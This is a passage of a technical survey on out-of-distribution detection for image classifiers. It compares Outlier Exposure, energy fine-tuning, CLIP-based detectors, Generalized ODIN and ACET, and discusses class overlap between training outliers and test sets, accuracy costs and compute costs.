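Tuning on ID images instead of outliers lowers the result by about one point on average, but the loss can be larger. When Park and colleagues added ReAct's limit on the features, the ImageNet-1K result rose from 85.74% to 88.04% for FOLD, which is tuned on outliers, but fell from 84.38% to 83.85% for AutoFOLD, which is tuned on ID images. Which design scored higher therefore depended on the tuning data. One possible cause is that masking changes only the logits. The masked copy keeps the features of a normal image, so it can't show how the features of a real OOD image would differ.

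FOLD's apparent lead also depends on the source of the tuning data. When tuned on outliers, FOLD beats ReAct (86.28%) and nearest neighbours (86.23%) by almost a point on average. AutoFOLD scores about the same as those two, at 86.24%, but the comparison is unfair to AutoFOLD because their figures come from OpenOOD and so rely on its outliers. Mondal and colleagues tuned ReAct and nearest neighbours on removed ID classes instead, using the same test sets and types of network. Averaged in the same way, their results are 86.15% for ReAct and 85.92% for nearest neighbours. When no detector is tuned on OOD data, the three are therefore within about a third of a point of each other, and AutoFOLD does not require training the 12 to 80 additional networks per dataset that the removed-class method used.

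## When is outlier data a fair advantage?

Some methods use OOD data for much more than choosing settings. Outlier Exposure, for example, trains the whole classifier on outliers. Critics object that these images can reveal what the test will contain. That depends on how closely the outliers match the test images, which varies a lot between experiments.

### How Outlier Exposure works

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer with a changed loss. ID images keep the usual cross-entropy loss. Outliers have no correct class, so the loss on them is lowest when all K classes get the same probability. For an ID image x of class y and an outlier x′, the loss is

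$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x')\right)$$

The weight λ is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. If an outlier gets logits of 4, 2 and 1, its probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the term in brackets is 1.84. With three classes, the term is lowest when the logits are equal, at log 3 (about 1.10), so training pushes them together. After fine-tuning, the detector is MSP again and takes no more compute to run than before.

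Each training step needs one batch of ID images and one of outliers. Liu and colleagues, who copied this training set-up, give the batch sizes as 128 and 256, with ten passes over the ID data. For CIFAR, that adds up to about a million outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues drew theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, but found that 50,000 of them worked almost as well. A developer with few outliers can cycle through the set repeatedly, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*.

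The table gives average AUROCs from Hendrycks and colleagues, who chose λ on separate validation outliers and did not adjust it for each test set.

| Classifier trained on | MSP | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 82.7 | 97.7 |
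| Film reviews (text) | 61.6 | 89.3 |

These are large gains, though the tests are fairly easy. The CIFAR-10 average, for instance, includes random noise and blobs, on which Outlier Exposure scored above 99%.

A little algebra shows what the loss teaches. Suppose every ID image has one clear class, and a picture x occurs with density q(x) among ID images and o(x) among outliers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the correct class gets the probability

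$$p_y(x) = \frac{q(x) + \lambda\, o(x)/K}{q(x) + \lambda\, o(x)}$$

A picture that occurs only among ID images gets a confidence of 1, and one that occurs only among outliers gets 1/K. If it is equally common in both, with λ = 0.5 and ten classes, it gets 0.70. So the network learns how common a picture is among ID images compared with the outliers it was given. For a picture that occurs in neither set, the formula is zero divided by zero, and the network's confidence depends entirely on how it generalises, which is why the choice of outliers matters so much.

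### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues use outliers to widen the gap in energy instead. They add this term to the cross-entropy loss, with a weight of 0.1:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \max\left(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x')\right)^2$$

An ID image adds to the loss only if its energy is above the margin m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an ID image with an energy of −11.19 adds 11.81², or about 139, before weighting, and an outlier at −7.11 adds 2.11², or about 4.5. Training therefore lowers ID energies and raises outlier energies until both groups are past their margins.

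The margin m_in has to be lower than m_out. The paper lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and values from −15 to −27 for m_out. This looks like a slip, because with those values the two groups' energies could overlap without penalty. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference between the two energies. The difference settled, but the energies kept drifting and training was less stable.

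On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning had an average FPR95 of 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure and 33.01% for the energy score without outliers. The two fine-tuned versions differed by only 0.62 points in AUROC. Energy fine-tuning needs outliers for validation as well as training, because Liu and colleagues chose the margins on a validation set of outliers.

### Free information or a preview of the test?

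Developers should be able to use outliers because they are easy to find and contain information that could make a detector safer. Pictures and text are available in enormous quantities, and almost any developer can find 50,000 images that don't show the trained classes. *AP-OOD* (2026), which introduces a detector for text, concedes that outliers rarely represent what a system will meet in use. It argues that a detector should work without outliers and improve as more become available.

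The argument against training on outliers is that a detector may learn those particular outliers instead of how to recognise unfamiliar inputs in general. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, mostly leave out methods that train on OOD data for this reason. They tested ImageNet detectors on five kinds of unusual input, including new classes, adversarial attacks and computer-generated images. With a vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image in patches), ViM, which combines features and logits, reached an AUROC of 95.76% on new classes but only 56.85% on adversarial attacks. They conclude that detectors catch only the kinds of unusual input their designers had in mind. Since ViM uses no outliers, this shows that specialisation is a general problem, but not that outlier training makes it worse.

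Both sides are partly right, and they are often thinking of different kinds of outliers. Outliers can share classes with the OOD test images, resemble them without sharing classes, or be mostly unrelated to them.

### When the classes overlap

If a classifier trains on pictures of apples as outliers and the OOD test set contains apples, the test mostly measures whether the network has learned to recognise apples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some outlier classes in the first version of OpenOOD were also test classes, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

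For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues built new outlier sets. To make TIN-597, they started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and removed the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, which is a test set for the CIFAR classifiers. They then used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to remove another 203 classes related to those in CIFAR, which left 597. ImageNet-800, the outlier set for ImageNet-200, contains the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. They provide no outliers for ImageNet-1K itself because they found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test sets.

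Requiring outlier and test data to share no classes is stricter than requiring them to share no images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the classifier never trained on a CIFAR test image. But a collection that large almost certainly contains other images of the same kinds of objects. Both CIFAR sets were also drawn from it, so the outliers have the same style as the CIFAR images.

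The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) goes further than OpenOOD. It requires training outliers to come from the far-OOD group when the test uses near-OOD data, and from the near-OOD group when the test uses far-OOD data. This is a good rule because it tests whether what a detector learns from one kind of outlier helps with another. The paper is a little unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues in saying that the original Outlier Exposure allowed the outliers to overlap with the test distributions, since they required the two to be disjoint.

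Sometimes a developer knows which OOD inputs will turn up. A factory may have thousands of photographs of the foreign objects that end up on its conveyor belt, and it makes sense to use them. The natural comparison is then a classifier with an extra class for those objects. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* includes one for plant diseases and treats it as a rough upper limit on what is possible when the OOD inputs are known in advance.

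### Outliers that only resemble the test

With the overlap removed, Outlier Exposure still did very well on some of OpenOOD's tests. The table compares Outlier Exposure's AUROC with that of the best post-hoc method in each column, using results from Zhang and colleagues.

| Classifier trained on | Outlier Exposure, near | Best post-hoc, near | Outlier Exposure, far | Best post-hoc, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
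| CIFAR-10 | 94.82 | 90.64 (nearest neighbours) | 96.00 | 93.48 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.30 | 81.05 (maximum logit) | 81.41 | 82.92 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.84 | 83.69 (temperature scaling) | 89.02 | 93.90 (ASH) |

On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure leads by more than seven points on near-OOD data, which is a very large margin for this benchmark, but it is slightly behind on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the training outliers are to the test data. The outliers, TIN-597, come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD group. The two therefore look a lot alike, even though they show different things. The outliers look much less like the handwritten digits, house numbers and textures in the far-OOD group.

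The same explanation fits ImageNet-200, where the outliers are ordinary ImageNet photographs. They help a little with near-OOD objects but not with far-OOD plants and textures. Outlier Exposure even did worse than MSP on far-OOD (89.02% against 90.13%), although it uses the same kind of score. Outliers can still help with far-OOD on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure beat every post-hoc method on far-OOD too, and only training methods such as LogitNorm (96.74%), which needs no outliers, did better.

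Training on outliers also does not guarantee a good detector. MCD and UDG, two other methods that trained on TIN-597, reached only 77.07% and 78.02% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, less than MSP's 80.27%. Outlier Exposure's lead therefore comes from combining its loss with these outliers, and a table that credits only "extra data" would be misleading.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes but not on MNIST, whose white digits on black look least like photographs. The classifier also became more than 10% less accurate on altered pictures of its own classes, presumably because it had learned to give low confidence to any slightly unusual image.

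Their clearest demonstration uses the older idea of an extra "unknown" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the unknown class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure works better than an extra class, but both methods must generalise from the outliers used in training.

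### Do outliers help on larger problems?

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that Outlier Exposure nearly solved the usual small-scale benchmarks. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and 300,000 random web images as outliers, it raised the average AUROC of MSP over six OOD sets from 93.41% to 98.57%. They then moved to larger images and tried outliers from two sources, Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC-15M (15 million web photographs).

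The table shows AUROCs for the maximum logit score, averaged over an easy and a hard set of unknown classes in each column. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers have to notice unfamiliar species or models. (The paper prints a lower overall figure for YFCC-15M, 71.12%, which doesn't match its individual results.)

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
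| Ordinary | 77.7 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 79.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC-15M | 76.0 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Outlier Exposure performs poorly at scale, but the table suggests that fine distinctions between classes may be as much of an obstacle. With Places as the outlier data, the method slightly improved detection on ImageNet, the largest of the four problems, and harmed it most on birds. A network can learn what a non-bird looks like from photographs of kitchens and beaches, but the test requires it to notice an unfamiliar bird.

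To measure similarity, Wang and colleagues computed the average distance between the features of each OOD test image and those of its K nearest outliers:

$$D = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\left(z_i^{\text{test}},\, z_{i,k}^{\text{outlier}}\right)$$

Detection was worse when this distance was larger, in both small and large tests, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. The training images most similar to an OOD test image were usually outliers in the small tests, but often not in the large ones. The evidence is a correlation over a modest number of datasets, but changing the outliers also had the expected effect. When Wang and colleagues used YFCC-15M as the outliers for CIFAR-10, detection was no better than with the 300,000 random images.

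Hendrycks and colleagues had reported the opposite, that outliers need not be close to the test data. In their example, a classifier of house numbers got better at detecting emojis after training on natural images. But MSP already had an AUROC of 98.0% on that task, and house numbers are such a narrow category that a network can learn the boundary around them from almost any other pictures. The boundary is much more complicated for a thousand varied classes, or for 200 kinds of bird.

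Recent work has also used outliers with ImageNet-1K, where OpenOOD provides none. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took its outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of the full ImageNet collection. Plain Outlier Exposure averaged 81.58% AUROC, well below the 88.14% of Mahalanobis++, a recent post-hoc method. The paper's own method, RecOE, reached 91.06%. It learns one set of directions that describes ID features and another that describes outlier features, and the score depends on which set reconstructs a new image's features better.

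RecOE's lead may not come from the outliers alone, because fine-tuning also raised the classifier's accuracy from 68.72% to about 76%, while the post-hoc methods used the less accurate network. In a fairer comparison, Shen and colleagues froze the network and used the outliers only to learn the two sets of directions. The AUROC was then 88.18%, practically the same as that of Mahalanobis++ without any outliers, although FPR95 was almost three points lower. Most of RecOE's lead in AUROC therefore depends on retraining the network.

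RecOE beat Mahalanobis++ only on near-OOD data, by 88.51% to 81.51%, and was slightly behind on far-OOD data. SSB-hard, the usual hard test for ImageNet-1K, draws its classes from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of RecOE's outliers. For any near-OOD test built this way, we would need to check whether the test and the outliers share classes before calling RecOE's lead fair.

### Choosing, inventing or collecting outliers

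Using more varied outliers improves detection up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, another overall measure of detection, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively. When the datasets were swapped, outliers from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped.

*AOE* (2026) changes what the network is trained to predict for an outlier. A wolf resembles a dog more than a truck, so training the network to give it equal probabilities for "dog", "cat" and "truck" may erase useful information. AOE instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. At a temperature of 4, for example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give targets of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23 rather than one third each. The temperature is learned during training. According to the paper, the advantage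 shrinks when the outliers have little to do with the ID classes, because the softened targets are then nearly equal.

The best method can also change with the outliers, so a ranking of methods that train on outliers may not hold for a different outlier set. RecOE beat Outlier Exposure by more than nine points with ImageNet-21K-P. But when Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE's AUROC was 80.78% and Outlier Exposure's was 85.78%, though RecOE still had the lower FPR95.

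Outliers can also be synthetic. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to ID images, but the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generator trained to produce examples near the edge of the ID classes worked a little better. On CIFAR-10, they raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, whereas real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

Later methods generate features instead of whole images. VOS, the best known, can be tested fairly directly by comparing it with the energy score on an ordinary classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the two differ by at most 0.15 points on near-OOD for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. VOS gained about 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 far-OOD and almost nothing elsewhere. NPOS, a related method, scored an excellent 94.49% on ImageNet-200 far-OOD but only 79.40% on near-OOD.

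Researchers still have good reasons to make artificial outliers. *BootOOD* (2025), which makes them from ID features, points out that even carefully chosen real outliers may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD problem. Outliers made from ID features also can't leak test classes, so methods that use them belong with those that need extra training but no extra data. This grouping is less clear for methods that use a modern image generator, because the generator was trained on a huge collection of images and the method therefore uses outside data indirectly.

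A developer could also collect unlabelled images from the place where the system will run. These images match the cameras, lighting and backgrounds the system will use them with, but some will show classes the network was trained on. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for this kind of mixed data. If all the outliers come from a separate dataset, the network can learn to tell the two datasets apart rather than to tell known classes from unknown ones.

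Under the Outlier Exposure formula, a modest share of ID images in the unlabelled data would probably do limited harm. Suppose 20% of the unlabelled images show ID classes. With λ = 0.5, the pull towards equal probabilities on an ID image has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For ten classes, the ideal probability of the correct class falls from 1 to (1 + 0.01)/1.1, about 0.92, still far above the 0.1 for a pure outlier. Real networks don't match this ideal exactly, and specialised methods try to separate the ID images from the outliers first. UDG is one of these methods, so its weak results in OpenOOD, where the outliers contain no ID classes, may understate how well it works on mixed data.

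Unlabelled data of this kind resemble the test data more closely than any public outlier set does, yet they are arguably the fairest to use, because a developer can get them. This holds only if the test images come from a later or separate sample. The results apply to systems that can collect such data before launch, and they shouldn't be compared with those of a detector that had to work on the first day without them.

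### Is pretraining hidden outlier data?

Many developers now build a classifier from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset, which may include the "unknown" classes. CLIP learned to match web images with their captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. DINOv2 learned from a large image collection without labels. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K covers thousands of classes outside ImageNet-1K, including those in SSB-hard.

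Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs as outliers. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs and it gave them similar features. A network already trained on many images of dogs doesn't have this problem, even if nobody labelled the dogs "unknown".

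Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size on ImageNet-1K. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD than the transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on its features, was better in every comparison. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K had shown no clear advantage over ResNets, so pretraining is a more likely explanation for these gains than the type of network.

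Part of this benefit may come from test classes appearing in the training data. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this problem "OOD information leakage" and recommends tests from specialised fields such as pathology and satellite imagery. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), the source of the pretraining data mattered more than the amount. Among CLIP versions with the same ID accuracy, those trained on one image collection (WIT) detected OOD inputs better than those trained on another (LAION).

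Research on whether CLIP can classify familiar objects in unfamiliar styles provides more direct evidence of contamination. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports an earlier finding that CLIP's training data contain exact or near copies of images from many test sets. CLIP still did well after researchers corrected for the copies. But a version trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other artistic images of objects, so CLIP had benefited from seeing those styles in training, even without the exact test images. The equivalent experiment for detection would be to retrain CLIP without any pictures of the OOD classes. This would be expensive, but it would show how much of CLIP's advantage depends on those pictures.

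*ICONIC-444* (2026) instead tests CLIP on images unlikely to be in its training data. The dataset contains 3.1 million industrial images. On one of its simpler tasks, which involves almonds, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised methods. We would expect this if CLIP depends on having trained on similar data, but it isn't a clean test of leakage from the OOD classes. CLIP was also worse at classifying the ID images, so it may just represent almonds poorly.

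*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), another survey, responds to this problem by counting an input as OOD for CLIP if its class is missing from the list of ID classes, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. This definition makes sense for users, because someone sorting pictures of cats and dogs wants to reject cars and benefits if the network already knows what a car is. But it doesn't make it fair to compare CLIP with a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The same would be true of a network trained using Outlier Exposure with cars among the outliers.

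Unlike Outlier Exposure, pretraining uses data that nobody chose with the OOD test in mind, and the same network can serve many different tasks. This should count in its favour. Pretraining also leaves plenty of errors. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of new classes, which gives it far more help than any real detector gets. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC was more than five points below 100%. They call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

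### Outliers in the form of words

CLIP makes it possible to supply outliers without any pictures. Because it compares images with text, a detector can add a list of "negative" words, names of things outside the ID classes, and check whether an image matches those better. If s_i is the scaled similarity between the image and a word, the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID classes:

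$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{ID}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{ID}} e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in \text{negative}} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a car has similarities of 20 with "cat" and 21 with "dog". With only these two classes, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. Adding "car", with a similarity of 26, reduces the combined probability of the two ID classes to below 1%, so the detector easily rejects the photograph.

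This method should count as using outlier data, even though it needs no training and a dictionary is free, because the words serve the same purpose as outlier images. Like those images, they may overlap with the test classes. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, so a long list of WordNet nouns probably contains the names of many test classes. Deleting those names from the list and rerunning the test would show how much of the score depends on them, and would take far less work than building TIN-597 did.

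## What do accuracy loss, adversarial training and slow inference cost?

A detector that needs no outlier images or word lists can still have drawbacks. Some training methods make the classifier less accurate, some take many times longer to run, and some detectors slow down every prediction. A developer has to weigh these drawbacks against better detection.

### Is one percentage point a real loss?

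Macêdo and Ludermir say a method has no accuracy drop if it never loses more than one percentage point. Some allowance is reasonable, because accuracy varies between training runs. In their results, the standard deviation over five runs is between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

However, losing a percentage point of accuracy matters more on some datasets than on others. The ordinary classifiers trained by Zhang and colleagues misclassify 4.94% of CIFAR-10 images and 22.75% of CIFAR-100 images, so losing one more point means 20% more errors on CIFAR-10 but only about 4% more on CIFAR-100.

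The word "never" also makes the rule stricter for methods that researchers test on more datasets. RotPred, which also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, matched or beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.22 points less accurate, so it fails the rule, but it would have passed in a paper without CIFAR-100. With three runs and a standard deviation of 0.38 points, we can't be sure that the true drop is above one point.

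Zhang and colleagues write that most training methods lose less than 1% accuracy. That is true on three of their four datasets, but on CIFAR-100, seven of the twelve methods with a reported accuracy lost more. A one-point threshold is acceptable as a rough filter, but a table should list a loss of 0.9 points as 0.9 rather than "no loss", since the number takes up no more space.

### Generalized ODIN and its missing points

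*Generalized ODIN* starts from an explanation of overconfidence. A classifier's probability for "dog" assumes that the image belongs to one of the trained classes. By the rule for conditional probability,

$$p(\text{dog} \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(\text{dog and ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

For an OOD image, both numbers on the right should be low. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier still reports 0.9. The method therefore builds each logit as a fraction, in the hope that the network will learn the two parts separately:

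$$z_i = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

In the version that performed best, h_i is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a set of weights for class i. The divisor g is a number between 0 and 1 that an additional small layer computes from the same features. Suppose the largest h is 0.8 for one image and 0.3 for another, and g is 0.05 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Their largest logits are then nearly equal, at 16 and 15, despite the large difference in h. The detector alters the image as ODIN does, then uses the largest h as its score. It chooses the size of the alteration from six values, using only ID images.

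Nothing forces h and g to behave like the two probabilities, because no OOD images are used to teach the network the difference. Detection did improve a lot, but classification got worse on datasets with many classes:

| Experiment | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Generalized ODIN (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.2 | 95.1 | −0.1 |
| Original paper, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.0 | 75.9 | −1.1 |
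| Original paper, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 78.5 | 75.8 | −2.7 |
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06 | 94.70 | −0.36 |
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25 | 74.46 | −2.79 |
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37 | 84.56 | −1.81 |
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 76.18 | 74.85 | −1.33 |

OpenOOD's shared training recipe, which gives CIFAR classifiers 100 passes over the data, explains little of the 2.79-point drop. The drop was almost the same in the original experiments, which used 200 passes and a larger ResNet.

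*Generalized ODIN* suggests that g gives the network another way to reduce its loss, while Macêdo and Ludermir suspect that the additional layer overfits. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, reduced the accuracy drop on the ResNet-34 to one point, which fits either explanation. According to Macêdo and Ludermir, it also reduced detection performance by about 10%.

Another version of the method, which uses an ordinary product instead of the cosine, got better at detection with dropout. Its accuracy was 77.4%, which is 0.8 points below an ordinary classifier with the same dropout and 1.1 points below one without it. It therefore passes the one-point rule only when the baseline also uses dropout.

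CSI, which trains on additional tasks that need no labels, fell much further in OpenOOD, to 61.60% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The training recipe may well matter here, because a method trained so differently could need a different schedule or network to classify well. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official code and settings whenever possible, but the 61.60% is still best treated as CSI's result in this set-up. CSI's lower accuracy also didn't come with better far-OOD detection. Its AUROC was 66.31%, compared with 77.76% for MSP and 85.67% for Generalized ODIN.

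### When is lost accuracy worth it?

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs and 1% of them are OOD. A 2.79-point drop in accuracy adds about 2,760 errors on the 99,000 ID inputs, while even a perfect detector can catch only the 1,000 OOD inputs. If all errors are equally bad, the drop does more harm than the detector can prevent. A one-point drop, which the rule ignores, adds 990 errors and cancels almost all of a perfect detector's benefit.

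The answer changes if OOD inputs are more common or more dangerous. Let π be the OOD share, d the accuracy drop, and g the increase in the share of OOD inputs caught (not the divisor above). The trade pays if one accepted OOD input costs more than this many ordinary misclassifications:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\, d}{\pi\, g}$$

The table gives the break-even value for a drop of 2.79 points.

| OOD share | New detector catches every OOD input, old one caught none | New detector catches half more |
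|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.9 | 55.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If accepting an OOD input is as harmful as misclassifying an ID input, the trade is worthwhile only when the OOD share exceeds 2.7% for the perfect detector, or 5.3% for the one that catches half more. In a medical system, accepting an OOD scan could easily be as harmful as misclassifying ten ID scans, and then the trade is worthwhile at an OOD share of 1%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which cancel if both systems flag the same 5% of ID inputs. It also slightly overstates the harm from lower accuracy, because the detector will flag some of the newly misclassified images.

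A detector that lowers classification accuracy should be compared with the best detector that doesn't. In the original DenseNet experiment on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, Generalized ODIN caught 77.0% of them, compared with 18.9% for MSP and 43.3% for Mahalanobis tuned on ID data. If 1% of 100,000 inputs are OOD, Generalized ODIN's 1.1-point drop in accuracy adds about 1,090 classification errors. It catches 581 more OOD inputs than MSP, but only 337 more than Mahalanobis. To justify the added errors, missing an OOD input must therefore be at least 3.2 times as bad as a classification error when the alternative is Mahalanobis, compared with 1.9 times when it is MSP.

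IsoMax+ detected 78.2% in the same test, with a classifier only 0.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one. The two results come from different laboratories, so the small lead doesn't show which method is better, but good detection evidently doesn't require losing much accuracy.

### Using a separate network for detection

A developer can also avoid the accuracy loss by using separate networks for classification and detection. An ordinary network labels the images as accurately as before, and a second one, trained with Generalized ODIN or CSI, only flags those that are out-of-distribution.

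Using a second network to score images avoids the accuracy drop, but the developer has to train and store two networks. Each image goes through both, which roughly doubles the computation. Running them in parallel avoids the extra delay but not the extra energy use. If the second network also alters the image before scoring it, the computation increases further.

A separate detector can also miss the classifier's mistakes, because its score doesn't depend on the classifier. A score from the classifier itself often drops when it is about to mislabel an image. A developer with enough computing power for two networks could instead average the predictions of two ordinary classifiers, which usually raises accuracy, so a separate detector should be compared with that pair using a simple detection score. A separate detector is still a reasonable choice when there is computing power to spare and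 OOD inputs are rare but dangerous. A comparison should list it with no accuracy drop and twice the inference compute.

### How ACET trains on adversarial noise

ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) makes training take much more computation but doesn't slow prediction. Hein and colleagues proposed it alongside their theorem about ReLU networks. They add noise images to the training data and train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. Half of these images are random pixels, half are training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are then blurred.

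Plain noise turned out to be too easy. A network trained on it gave noise images a confidence of about 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but small changes to the same images pushed the confidence back up to 98.5%. ACET therefore looks for the worst change during training. For an ID image x of class y and a noise image z, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)$$

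The inner part searches all images u in which no pixel differs from z by more than ε, and finds the one that makes the network most confident. Training then lowers the confidence on that image.

ACET limits the size of the perturbation to ε because an unlimited search could turn the noise into a perfect picture of a dog, and the network would learn to be unsure about dogs. If ε is close to zero, ACET is almost the same as training on plain noise. Hein and colleagues used 0.3 for every dataset, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Such a large change is safe for noise because the result still doesn't look like an object.

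With web photographs as outliers, however, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) set ε to 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls ACET with photographs a "substantially harder task" than with noise. So ε may be constant for one kind of outlier, but a developer who changes the outliers has to choose it again.

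ACET's search takes 40 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Half of every batch is noise, so by a rough count, ACET needs 30 to 40 times the computation of ordinary training. Macêdo and colleagues also say that adversarial training may be impractical for large images.

### What the extra training buys

The table shows AUROCs from Hein and colleagues. "Adversarial noise" is noise that an attacker has altered, using 200 search steps, to raise the network's confidence.

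| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary training | Plain noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (classrooms) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (classrooms) | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
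| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

House numbers become much easier to detect, while detection of the other photographs hardly changes. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training data. House numbers have large smooth areas, so they may look more like blurred noise than a classroom does. The same pattern appears in Macêdo and colleagues' comparison with IsoMax, where all three of ACET's wins involved house numbers as training or test images.

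Plain noise also accounts for most of the gain on house numbers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, plain noise added 12.8 points and the adversarial search added another 0.3. For a developer who expects only natural OOD inputs, that extra gain is too small to justify 30 times the computation.

The search helps against an attacker, but only partly. According to *HALO* (2025), ACET defends against OOD inputs disguised as ID ones, but not against ID inputs altered so that the detector rejects them. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ACET's average FPR95 under attack was above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. ACET also gives no guarantee, because a stronger search might find a change that training missed. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the network's confidence across all permitted changes, and train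 the network to lower that limit.

### Does ACET reduce accuracy?

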